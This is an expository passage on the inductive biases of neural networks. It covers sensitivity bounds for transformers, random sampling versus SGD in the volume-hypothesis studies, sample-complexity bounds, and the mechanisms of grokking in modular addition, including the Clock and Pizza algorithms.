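Parity on N bits has a sensitivity of N at every input, the highest possible. Majority has a sensitivity of zero at most inputs, because flipping one bit changes the output only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal.

Transformers have trouble with sensitive functions because attention averages over positions. With N positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only about 1/N. Layer normalisation divides by the spread of the internal signals, so it amplifies this change strongly only when the spread is close to zero. Kövér and colleagues prove that this happens in only a very small part of weight space, so for a given long input, nearly every random setting of the weights leaves the output almost unchanged when a bit is flipped.

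Their main theorem concerns a transformer with L layers that represents each position with D numbers. With probability 1, a random setting of its weights gives a function with at least

N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5)

inputs of sensitivity zero, for every sufficiently large N. With two layers and D = 64, the exponent is 10.75. Parity has no such inputs at any length, so the settings that compute it at every length, with a fixed margin of confidence, have a total volume of zero. The formula guarantees at least one input only if D is more than about ten times the number of layers, but standard transformers easily meet this condition.

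This bias does not arise just because functions with low sensitivity are more numerous. If each output were an independent coin flip, the function would have at least one input of sensitivity zero only about 63% of the time. Experiments with four ways of drawing random weights showed an even stronger skew towards zero than the theorem requires, and much of that skew remained after training.

The theorem builds on 2024 work by Hahn and Rofin, from which Kövér and colleagues adapted the bound on how much one flipped bit can change the output, given the amplification in each layer. Hahn and Rofin's results were about average sensitivity, while the new theorem is about how many inputs have each level of sensitivity. The function that returns the first bit has an average sensitivity of only 1, but no input has a sensitivity of zero, so the new theorem rules it out along with parity.

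In the experiments, transformers reliably learned the first-bit function at moderate lengths but failed on parity. The theorem cannot explain this difference, because it applies to both functions only when inputs are sufficiently long and does not specify how long.

Kövér and colleagues call functions like parity "provably unlearnable", but this claim is too strong for networks trained by gradient descent. In the two-weight model from the previous section, the exact fits form a line, which has zero area in the plane. Random weights would almost never land on that line, yet gradient descent reaches it. To show that training cannot learn parity, one would also need to show that the gradient does not lead to weights that compute it.

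The main theorem also assumes that layer normalisation divides by the exact spread. Adding a small constant to prevent division by zero puts an upper limit on the amplification. Kövér and colleagues prove that no setting of the weights can then compute any non-constant function with a fixed margin at every length, including majority, which transformers learn well at moderate lengths.

### Rough measures and small networks

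Parity also shows why the choice of complexity measure matters. Its program is short, but its table of 128 outputs gets a middling Lempel-Ziv score of about 90. Mingard's thesis uses a third measure, the length of the shortest formula that is an OR of ANDs. For parity on seven bits, this formula needs 64 ANDs of seven bits each, the most that any function of seven bits can require. In a simplified network with discrete weights, Mingard finds that random weights exponentially favour functions with short formulas, and that weight decay strengthens the preference. A preference for simple functions would therefore favour parity if simplicity is measured by program length, but disfavour it if simplicity is measured by formula length.

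For most functions, though, the measures agree well enough for the main result to hold. Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated their analysis with the size of the smallest Boolean expression and with two measures related to sensitivity, and common functions were simple by all of them. They also tested whether the networks merely favour tables with mostly zeros or mostly ones. Among target functions with as many zeros as ones, the networks still generalised better on those with lower Lempel-Ziv scores.

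The networks did better than random guessing on some functions with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score when another network had generated those functions. They did no better than guessing on truly random functions. The researchers take this as a sign that the bias follows some regularity that the Lempel-Ziv measure doesn't capture. If so, the measure understates the bias and doesn't show exactly what the networks are biased toward.

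Going beyond seven bits requires approximations. Valle Pérez and colleagues tried 250 random weight settings of a four-layer convolutional network and recorded how each one divided 1,000 CIFAR-10 images into two classes. A Gaussian process approximation gave higher probabilities to labellings that changed less often between neighbouring images.

They also used the prior to bound the test error. If P(S) is the probability that random weights label all m training examples correctly, then a learner that samples from the prior among the functions that fit has an expected error ε satisfying

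−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1),

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set. For 10,000 handwritten digits in two classes, the bound was 13.4%, while the measured error of the trained network was 2.3%. For CIFAR-10, the figures were 48.5% and 32.0%, so there the bound was barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

The bound for digits corresponds to a P(S) of about 10^−620. This is far larger than the probability of labelling 10,000 images correctly by flipping coins, which is about 10^−3010. The difference shows how much the architecture favours the true labels before any training. As the researchers randomised more of the labels, P(S) fell by many orders of magnitude and the bound rose along with the measured error.

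These figures again depend on the assumed size of the weights. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured the weights of networks trained with SGD and found a variance about a tenth of the value used in the calculation. Using the measured variance raised the bounds above 50%, which makes them useless for two classes. The researchers suggest that SGD may itself favor better solutions, an effect that a prior based on random weights would not include.

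## Random sampling against gradient descent in image classifiers

For seven-bit functions, training mostly found those that random weights were already likely to produce. If the same is true of image classifiers, gradient descent may matter only because it is fast, and any other way of fitting the training images would give a network about as good. Chiang, Ni and colleagues proposed this in *Loss landscapes are all you need* (2022) and called it the volume hypothesis. It holds that solutions that generalise well fill most of the region of weight space where the network fits all the training data, so almost any search would land on one.

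The most direct test is to search without gradients. In guess and check, a program draws all of a network's weights at random and discards the network unless it classifies every training example correctly, repeating until one passes. The networks that pass are a fair sample of the interpolating region, the set of weights that fit all the training data. If they do as well on test images as networks trained with SGD, then SGD is no better than random sampling at selecting solutions that generalize.

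Guess and check works only for tiny training sets. Coin flips would correctly label 16 images from two classes once in 65,536 tries on average, and 32 images once in 4.3 billion. With ten classes, labelling 30 images correctly by chance would take about 10^30 tries. Random networks don't follow these odds exactly, but the number of tries still grows exponentially with the number of images. Much of the dispute over the volume hypothesis comes from the different ways researchers have tried to get around this limit.

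### SGD as a Bayesian sampler

The guess-and-check method samples from the Bayesian posterior, because it finds each function that fits the training data in proportion to that function's prior probability. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) asked whether SGD also samples from this posterior.

The researchers used two-class tasks drawn from handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar signals. They treated two networks as the same function if both gave the same labels to a fixed set of test examples. For each task, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random starting weights and counted how often each function appeared. In most experiments, training stopped after the first pass through the data in which the network got every training example right. They estimated the posterior with the infinite-width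 Gaussian process approximation.

The functions that fit the training data had posterior probabilities that varied over hundreds of powers of ten. SGD mostly found functions from the tiny fraction with the highest probabilities, and within that fraction it found the more probable ones more often. This pattern held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for Adam and three other variants of SGD. Changing the optimiser or the batch size had a measurable but small effect. Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main source of inductive bias and that the optimiser has only a second-order effect.

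Those second-order differences could still matter for accuracy. The probabilities span hundreds of powers of ten, so a function that SGD finds ten times as often as predicted looks like a good match, but a few such discrepancies can change the average test accuracy substantially. With the cross-entropy loss, which is standard for classifiers, the researchers calculated posterior probabilities only for functions that the optimiser had found, so they could not detect a probable function that SGD avoids. With the squared-error loss, they sampled functions independently from the optimiser and the posterior.

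### Sixteen digits and the size of the starting weights

Chiang and colleagues avoided the infinite-width approximation by running guess and check on ordinary networks. They concluded that randomly drawn networks generalise about as well as trained ones with a similar loss. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. The task was to tell handwritten 0s from 7s using 16 training images, and they collected 2,000 networks with each method. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues used, average test accuracy was 83.6% for SGD and 82.8% for guess and check.

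Those starting weights had made SGD perform worse. Chiang and colleagues drew every weight uniformly between −1 and 1, whereas the usual Kaiming initialisation makes weights smaller in layers with more inputs. In a layer with 400 inputs, a typical weight is about 0.07 in size with Kaiming initialisation and 0.58 with the uniform draw. Large weights produce large scores, so the loss on an example and its gradient are close to zero almost as soon as the example is on the correct side of the boundary. SGD then practically stops while some training images are still very near the boundary. With Kaiming initialisation, SGD averaged 96.3%.

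Rescaling the weights did not help guess and check, because rescaling a ReLU layer scales both class scores equally without changing the predicted class. When SGD started from a fair initialization, the randomly drawn networks made more than four times as many errors as the networks trained with SGD.

Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already classified every training image correctly. Their loss was still above zero, so SGD kept moving the weights, and almost all of the networks improved on the test images. In this task, the solutions that SGD prefers occupy only a small part of the interpolating region. Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training when a network first classified every training image correctly, which may have hidden some of this improvement, although they also ran some experiments with longer training.

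The gap between the two methods grew with network width, because SGD generalised better in wider networks while guess and check stayed about the same. This held for digits and CIFAR-10 photographs, and for three architectures. The share of random networks that fitted the training data also stayed constant. Wider networks trained with SGD had larger margins, so SGD was finding better solutions even though the solutions found by random sampling had not improved.

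Adding layers consistently made guess and check worse, while SGD either stagnated or got worse. Peleg and Hein therefore attribute the benefit of width to SGD and the harm from depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general, since deep networks do well with enough data and the experiments used at most 32 training images.

The narrowest LeNet did much better after training on 400 images. Weights that generalise well therefore exist in that network, but SGD does not select them when the training set has only a few images.

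### Typical solutions that beat SGD

Statistical physicists have methods for measuring volumes too small to find by random draws, usually by working with the logarithm of the volume, called the entropy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied one of these methods to a small network that classifies points on a spiral. Among weight settings with almost no training loss, the typical ones had very high test accuracy, and accuracy rose with depth.

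*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to four tasks and compared typical low-loss solutions with those found by SGD. The typical solutions did as well or better, contrary to what Peleg and Hein found. On MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the typical solutions scored about 76% and SGD's scored about 68%.

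Later studies apply the same approach to grokking. According to the talk abstract *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, gradient-based optimisers can get trapped in solutions that do not generalise, much as a liquid that cools too fast sets as a glass. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) reports that typical solutions are also more robust. After memorising new, noisy examples, typical networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while networks trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, fell to about 75%.

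A difference in method may explain part of the conflict with Peleg and Hein. Guess and check accepts any network that classifies every training image correctly, even if only barely. A very low loss also requires confident predictions, so selecting for low loss may favour solutions with larger margins, unless the networks achieve that loss just by having larger weights.

### Counting solutions too rare to draw

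Pakman and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the volume hypothesis fails for small training sets and becomes more accurate as they grow. To test this, they needed to measure the interpolating region for training sets too large for guess and check.

The researchers restricted every weight to +1 or −1 so that they could count networks instead of measuring a volume. Their base network has a convolutional layer with six filters, two fully connected layers and a total of 75,958 weights, which allows 2^75,958 networks. They wanted to know how test accuracy varies among the networks that classify every training image correctly.

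The Wang-Landau algorithm estimates such counts without finding every network. Suppose there are 1,000 bad networks and one good one. A random walk that is equally likely to jump to any network spends nearly all its time among the bad ones. If the algorithm accepts every move from bad to good but only one in 1,000 moves from good to bad, the walk divides its time evenly between the two groups. The acceptance rate that evens out the visits therefore gives the ratio of the group sizes.

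The program finds the right rates as it goes:

- It starts by assuming that all groups are equally large.
- Each time the walk visits a group, the program multiplies that group's estimated size by a factor f, initially about 2.72.
- It accepts a move from a group of estimated size g to one of estimated size g′ with probability min(1, g/g′), which pushes the walk towards groups it has rarely visited.
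- When the visits are roughly even, it replaces f with its square root and starts counting again.

After 17 of these reductions, each visit changes an estimate by less than 0.001%. The results give only the relative sizes of the groups, which are enough to find the most common test accuracy.

Pakman and colleagues grouped networks by the number of training images they got right, from all of them to all but five, and by test accuracy in steps of 0.1 percentage points. Each move typically flipped three to nine weights. Four or six walks ran at once in overlapping ranges of accuracy and sometimes exchanged networks. The longest run took 645 hours and nearly a billion steps per walk. To limit the computation, the researchers searched only a ten-point range of test accuracy in each case, using trial runs to place it around the peak.

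### From 30 training images to 600

The comparison used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has ten classes of clothing. The table shows test accuracy in per cent for the base network. The random column gives the most common accuracy among all networks that fit the training images.

| Data | Training images | Random | Gradient descent on all images | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
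| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

Choosing among ten classes at random gives 10% accuracy. With 30 MNIST training images, the architecture and training data alone raise accuracy to 28.5%, and gradient descent adds another 30.2 points. With 600 images, the architecture and data raise it to 75.0%, and gradient descent adds 13.5 points.

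Pakman and colleagues found a smaller gap between gradient descent and random sampling at 600 images than at 30 for all three of their networks on both datasets. The gap did not always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent fell from 25.7 points to 8.3 at 300 images, then rose to 12.6 at 600. With more data, the accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly around the typical value. The researchers conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

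How much gradient descent's advantage shrinks depends on the measure. With 30 MNIST images, the typical random solution in the base network makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 images it makes 2.2 times as many. This ratio rises for all three networks on MNIST and falls for all three on Fashion-MNIST. The gap in percentage points has to narrow eventually as both methods approach 100% accuracy, so on MNIST the narrowing is weak evidence that random sampling is catching up. For all three networks on both datasets, gradient descent with 300 images beats the typical random solution with 600.

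Training-set size also doesn't fully explain why the earlier studies disagree. Pakman and colleagues place Yang and colleagues' experiments among those with plenty of data, but the MNIST training set in the 2025 preprint has only 250 images. With 300 images, Pakman and colleagues found that all three of their networks did much better with gradient descent than with random sampling. The studies used different networks, and Yang and colleagues allowed continuous weights and selected for low loss. Yang and colleagues' SGD networks also scored only about 68%, compared with 77–84% for Pakman and colleagues' binary networks trained with SGD on 300 images, so a weak SGD baseline may account for some of the reported advantage.

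Binary weights are a serious limitation too, as Pakman and colleagues acknowledge. When every weight is +1 or −1, all networks of a given architecture have the same weight norm, so a preference for small weights cannot affect which one training selects. The gradient methods kept real-valued copies of the weights, rounded them to +1 or −1 to compute the outputs, and used Adam for the updates. Pakman and colleagues therefore compared random sampling with one way of training binary networks, which may select different solutions than ordinary SGD does.

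### What width did in each study

The studies disagree about whether a wider network contains a larger share of good solutions.

| Study | Effect of greater width |
|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | random solutions improve, when compared at the same normalised loss |
| Peleg and Hein | random solutions stay about the same, and SGD improves |
| Yang and colleagues | the advantage of typical solutions over SGD shrinks |
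| Pakman and colleagues | random solutions and both gradient methods improve |

Mingard and colleagues are missing from the table because their approximation assumes wide layers throughout.

Peleg and Hein attribute the earlier result to the way Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss for the size of the weights. Chiang and colleagues divided the network's output by the product of its layers' norms, which measures the margin poorly when widths differ. When Peleg and Hein divided by how steeply the output changes with the input, random solutions at a fixed value of the resulting loss got worse with width instead of better. They therefore based their own conclusion on test accuracy, which needs no normalisation.

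Yang and colleagues found that the advantage of typical solutions disappeared in networks of width 1,000 on a spiral-fitting task. The abstract of the journal version, *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026), also reports a larger advantage in narrower networks. Practical networks are usually wide, so this is evidence against volume as the main explanation for how well they generalise.

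Pakman and colleagues doubled the number of units in one layer from 64 to 128 and attribute the difference between their results and Peleg and Hein's to the particular networks and datasets. Their figures partly agree with the earlier finding. Averaged over the six combinations of dataset and training size, random solutions gained 1.5 points from the extra width and SGD gained about 4.5. But gradient descent on all images gained only about 1.5, and the SGD results varied a lot between runs, so some of SGD's larger gain may come from unstable training in the narrower network.

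In *Do neural networks need gradient descent to generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues proved that, for matrix factorisation, guess and check generalises worse as the factors get wider and better as the number of factors increases. A 2 × 2 table with top row (2, 4) and bottom row (1, x), where x is missing, shows why width hurts. If the factors have width 1, their product has rank 1, so any exact fit must have x = 2. If they are very wide, each entry is a sum of many independent random products, and with suitable scaling the four entries behave like independent draws from a normal distribution. The three known entries then give no information about x, and guess and check fills the gap with a random number centred on zero. Gradient descent started from small values favours tables close to rank 1, however wide the factors are.

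Depth helps because each additional random matrix stretches some directions more than others. After many multiplications, one singular value is much larger than the rest, so the product is close to rank 1 even without training.

These results do not apply directly to images. A very wide random network still gives similar outputs for similar images, whereas the rows and columns of a table have no similarity that a random factorisation could use. This may be why width did not harm guess and check in Peleg and Hein's experiments. Their result for depth was also the opposite of the matrix result.

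### A choice among about 1/p hypotheses

Guess and check can generalise even in a network with far more weights than training examples. Suppose a random draw computes the true rule with probability p. The true rule fits every training set, so guess and check stops by the time it draws that rule. It therefore tries at most 1/p functions on average, however many the network can represent. Berchenko (2024) and Buzaglo et al. (2024) both used this argument to treat guess and check as a choice from a small, finite class of functions, as Pakman et al. explain.

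A bad function, meaning one that is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs, fits N random examples by luck with probability at most (1 − ε)^N. With about 1/p functions to try, the chance that any bad one passes is at most roughly (1 − ε)^N / p. The number of examples needed to make this small grows only with the logarithm of 1/p. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2026), in *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity*, restate the exact result of Buzaglo and colleagues. If p is below 1/2 and δ below 1/5, then the error is less than ε with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

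N ≥ [ln(1/p) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε.

For p = 2^−100, an error of 5% and δ = 0.1, the bound requires about 1,570 examples. Each further halving of p adds only 14. The classical argument, applied to all 2^75,958 settings of Pakman and colleagues' base network, would require over a million examples for the same error. The bound covers only the number of examples, and guess and check could still take up to about 10^30 draws when p = 2^−100.

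The guarantee is useful only if p is not too small. The measured prior on Boolean functions suggests that p is relatively large for many simple rules. For larger networks, nobody can measure p by sampling weights at random, so theorists look for a lower bound on it instead.

### Narrow teachers

One way to find such a limit is to assume that a small network, the narrow teacher, computes the true rule. A larger network, the student, computes the same rule whenever it contains a copy of the teacher and its other units don't affect the output.

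One layer of a student might have 1,000 units that each receive 1,000 inputs, while the teacher has ten units per layer. For the student to contain the teacher, ten of the student's units need the right weights on the teacher's ten inputs and zeros on the other 990. This fixes 10,000 weights. The other 990 units can have any weights, because the units that copy the teacher in the next layer give them zero weight. If every weight takes one of Q values with equal probability, a random draw gets this layer right with probability at least Q^(−10,000), compared with Q^(−1,000,000) if all the weights had to be exact. In the sample bound, ln(1/p) therefore grows in proportion to the student's width, not its square.

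Rizvi-Martel and colleagues extended this argument to transformers. Their teachers are transformers that implement programs in C-RASP, the class of counting programs whose limits best predicted what transformers learned in the tests by Altabaa and colleagues. For a fixed program, a student with L layers and width d needs a number of examples proportional to Ld/ε, whereas counting all its weights would give Ld²/ε. The result connects what a transformer can represent to what a random search would select.

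The constants in Rizvi-Martel and colleagues' result are large. One of their example programs checks whether a string of brackets is balanced, using seven operations and nine variables. For a student with seven layers and width 512, their formula gives at least 330,000 fixed weights. If each weight has 256 possible values, guaranteeing an error below 5% takes about 37 million examples. They note that they count only one way of placing the teacher inside the student, so a better count would lower this number. They ran no experiments, and their result, like others of this kind, concerns guess and check. It would apply to ordinary training only if gradient descent selected solutions at least as good as random ones.

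### Is the volume hypothesis a tautology?

Pakman and colleagues raise a more basic objection to the hypothesis they tested, calling volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a foundational explanation. They argue that whether a solution generalises well depends on the test data as well as on the network and the training set. In the task with 0s and 7s, for example, the random networks labelled 82.8% of test images correctly. Reversing all the test labels would lower the same networks' score to 17.2% without changing their weights or the interpolating region.

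The hypothesis can still be tested despite this objection. For a fixed task, interpolating solutions have a definite typical accuracy, which could have matched SGD's 96.3% but did not. The objection is stronger against the hypothesis as an explanation. Even if training finds good solutions because most solutions are good, we still need to explain why most of them are good. Pakman and colleagues prefer to start from the simplicity bias of random weights, which can be defined without test data. They treat a large volume of good solutions as a consequence of that bias when the true rule is simple.

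The simplicity bias of random weights is already present in the guess-and-check results, so it cannot explain the further 13.5 points that Peleg and Hein measured for the optimiser with 16 images, or the same margin that Pakman and colleagues measured with 600. A test could separate the remaining explanations by estimating volumes for networks with continuous weights and several thousand training images, and comparing them with well-tuned SGD at several widths.

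## Modular addition: a memorised table and an algorithm in one network

Test accuracy shows that training selects some networks over others, but not how the selected networks work. For one small task, researchers have worked out a network's method from its weights. The task is addition modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Each input runs from 0 to 112, so there are 113² = 12,769 possible pairs of inputs.

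In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on a random 30% of these sums, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest. The network has more than 200,000 weights, over 50 per training example, which is plenty to store the answers. It receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 5 comes after 4. Every training step used all the training examples and included weight decay.

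The network fitted the training sums within about 1,400 steps, but its accuracy on the test sums stayed low for thousands more steps before rising to almost 100% after about 10,000. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and Power and colleagues had discovered it on similar tasks. The tiny ten-digit adders also improved suddenly late in training, but they had not first fitted a fixed set of training sums.

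### Addition on a circle

The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues recovered turns each number into a rotation. It works with a few frequencies, which are whole numbers k, and does the following for each one:

- It places the number a on a circle, k·a/113 of a full turn from the start. With w = 2πk/113, the coordinates of this point are cos(wa) and sin(wa).
- It adds the two rotations with the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
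- It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b−c)), which is 1 if c is correct and less than 1 otherwise.

The network then adds each candidate's scores across all frequencies. Sums that wrap round need no separate step, as on the dial in Ganesan's ten-digit adder.

Take 100 + 50 with k = 14. Since 14 × 100 = 1,400 leaves a remainder of 44 when divided by 113, the number 100 lies 44/113 of a turn round the circle. By the same calculation, 50 lies at 22/113. The rotations add up to 66/113, which is exactly where 37 lies. But 45 lies at 65/113, so it scores 0.998 and is hard to tell apart from the right answer. Other frequencies separate the two. The main network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and with equal weight on each, the scores are:

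| Candidate | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| 53 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

No wrong answer scores higher than 53 does.

### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues found these waves throughout the network. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies have notable size in the embeddings, and later parts of the network use five of those six. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula with a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in the unit's output. A weighted sum of the five cosine terms explains 95% of the variation in the final scores.

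The researchers also removed parts of the output to test whether the network depends on these waves, which a good fit alone does not prove. Removing any one of the five frequencies increased the loss a lot. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, which means the rest of the output was slightly harmful noise. Four more networks trained from other seeds used the same algorithm, each with a different set of three or four frequencies.

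### Before the jump

Because the researchers knew the frequencies, they could follow the algorithm during training before it affected test accuracy. They repeatedly measured how well the network did on its training sums with the five frequencies removed. For the first 1,400 steps, removing them made little difference, because the network was memorising. From then until about step 9,400, the network did worse and worse without them, although the intact network's training and test losses hardly changed. It contained both the memorised table and the algorithm, and was gradually moving from one to the other. The sum of the squared weights fell throughout this period. Test accuracy jumped only in the last phase, from about step 9,400 to step 14,000, as weight decay removed what was left of the table.

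The jump in accuracy therefore comes at the end of a gradual change. In *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (Torkamani, Gouk and Sarkar, 2026), another measure, based on how closely the network's outputs for each answer cluster together, rises before test accuracy does.

Grokking requires a limited training set. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the sums, test accuracy rose without a delay. They also trained a network to add five-digit numbers, using new random sums at every step. It still learned the digits in sudden jumps, but training and test loss fell together. When they used only 700 fixed sums, the two losses separated and the network grokked.

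### The cost of a table

Once both solutions fit the training data, something has to favour the algorithm. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that it is cheaper in weight norm. Their networks minimise

cross-entropy + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights),

where α sets the strength of the weight decay. Like the logistic loss, the cross-entropy keeps falling as the correct answer's lead over the others grows. A larger lead usually needs larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Varma and colleagues call a mechanism inside the network efficient if it produces a large lead with a small weight norm. If the algorithm is more efficient than the table, the network can lower its loss by strengthening the algorithm and weakening the table, even though its training accuracy is already perfect.

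The delay has a separate cause, which is that the network learns the algorithm more slowly than it memorises the training examples. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation with two fixed answer tables, one correct everywhere and the other correct only on the training examples. Gradient descent adjusted only the strength of each. When the correct table needed smaller weights but was slower to learn, the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When it needed larger weights than the other table, the test loss never fell. When both tables were equally fast to learn, there was no delay.

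The simulation assumes the difference in speed, and Varma and colleagues list its cause in real networks as an open problem. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) suggests that the cause may be that an ordinary network has to learn to align its waves, even out their sizes and route the inputs all at once. It tests architectures that give the network less freedom in how it does this, with the aim of skipping the memorising phase.

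### The critical dataset size

The algorithm needs the same weight norm however many training sums there are, because it already gets new ones right, while a table needs extra weight norm to store each new sum that it gets wrong.

To see where the two costs cross, suppose that the table and the algorithm give correct answers the same lead. Let the algorithm need a squared weight norm of A, and let every stored sum add m to the squared norm of the table. With D training sums, the penalties are αA/2 for the algorithm and αmD/2 for the table. They are equal when

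D = A/m.

Varma and colleagues call this crossing point the critical dataset size. They argue that the table's weight-decay penalty rises with dataset size, but they don't claim that the rise is linear. The crossing point doesn't depend on α whether or not it is. Stronger weight decay can speed up the change from one solution to the other, but it shouldn't alter which one has the lower penalty.

They first measured the norm that the table and the algorithm each need to reach a fixed lead. To get networks that only memorise, they trained on random labels. To get networks that only use the algorithm, they trained on large datasets and checked the outputs for the expected waves. The memorising networks needed a larger norm as the dataset grew, while the networks using the algorithm did not. The norm varied a lot between seeds, and some tables needed a smaller norm than the algorithm.

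The account also implies that grokking should be reversible. Varma and colleagues trained networks on all 12,769 sums until they generalised perfectly, then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy dropped from nearly perfect to nearly zero, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this ungrokking. It differs from the forgetting that often happens when networks learn something new, because the researchers only removed examples. The drop came at almost the same subset size for every strength of weight decay they tried, as the calculation predicts. Most of the other arithmetic and symmetry tasks they tested gave the same result.

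Near the critical size, the account allows a network either to settle on one solution or to keep a mixture of both. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 sums and found at least six that ended with middling test accuracy after fitting the training data. This is weaker support for the account, because the account didn't require this result and many other runs stayed at middling accuracy only temporarily. One network trained on 1,532 sums reached about 55% test accuracy after eight million steps, stayed there for another ten million and then rose to 100%.

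That run also shows that a short experiment can be misleading. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking within 40,000 steps when they trained on 20% of the sums, about 2,550, although networks trained on fewer examples can eventually generalise. For addition modulo 53, their networks failed to generalise with the usual weight decay but succeeded when it was five times stronger. They suggest that a smaller table needs stronger weight decay to make the algorithm preferable. But if Varma and colleagues are right that the strength doesn't matter, the networks with weaker decay may have only needed more time.

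The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. Networks that started with the algorithm had about 70% test accuracy after further training on 800 to 1,000 sums, while a network that started from random weights needed about 2,000 sums to reach the same accuracy. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting weights affect which versions of the two solutions training finds. In the runs they compared, networks that started with the algorithm also ended with a lower training loss than those that started from random weights, so training may not reach a solution even when the objective favours it.

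### Clock and Pizza

Even if training favours simple algorithms, it can produce different ones for the same task. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers on 80% of the 3,481 possible sums modulo 59. Some networks used the algorithm described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. Others also placed the numbers on circles but combined them differently.

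The Clock has to multiply, because the trigonometric identities it uses contain products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Attention can do this because it multiplies values computed from the inputs by weights that also depend on the inputs. If the attention weights are constant, the layer can only add the two embeddings.

The alternative, the Pizza algorithm, uses the midpoint between the two numbers. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 5 and 2 + 4 both give 6, and both midpoints lie on the line from the centre to 3. The sums 7 + 11 and 8 + 10 also give 6 after wrapping round, and their midpoints lie on the line from the centre to 9. All four midpoints are therefore on one line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to identify the midpoint's line to find the sum.

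It can do so without multiplying the inputs. The midpoint is at the angle t = w(a+b)/2 or directly opposite, and |cos t| − |sin t| is approximately cos 2t, which is the cos(w(a+b)) that the Clock computes. The absolute values are the same at both angles, and a network with ReLU units can compute them easily because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 and the midpoint of 2 and 8 are both the centre, although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the score of the correct answer is multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close. The network compensates by using several circles, each with different pairs nearly opposite. In one Pizza network, a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and all six together gave 100%.

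The shrinking factor also helps identify the algorithm. When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of this network's three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

Zhong and colleagues mixed ordinary attention with constant attention in varying proportions to see what determines whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. Networks with mostly ordinary attention used the Clock, and those with mostly constant attention used the Pizza. The switch was sharp, and wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to use the Clock. At a width of 1,024, the researchers found a Pizza network even with fully ordinary attention, although it took several tries. They suggest that widening a network makes its feedforward layers more capable but adds little to attention, which still produces single numbers.

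The architecture determines which of the two algorithms a network learns, apparently because it makes some operations easier than others. Program length doesn't explain the difference, because both algorithms take only a few lines to write down. Both also get every sum right, and the training data are the same.

Most of the networks fitted neither description neatly. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The rest arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the study of the algorithms these networks used for later work. Their test for circles was strict, so some of these networks may still have used circles in part. Nanda and colleagues had found that every network that generalised with weight decay, including those with two layers, used some variant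 of the trigonometric algorithm. The different tests in the two papers may explain some of the disagreement.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) claims that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different solutions. In the earlier work it reviews, one-layer networks without attention used every available frequency, one-layer transformers used far fewer, and changing the training settings led to different mechanisms.

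The Clock and the Pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on the level of description. At a high level they are the same, because both place numbers on circles and give the highest score to the candidate at the right angle. They differ in the operations that produce the score, and the architecture determines which operations the network learns. A claim that training finds "the simple algorithm" therefore needs to specify the level of description.

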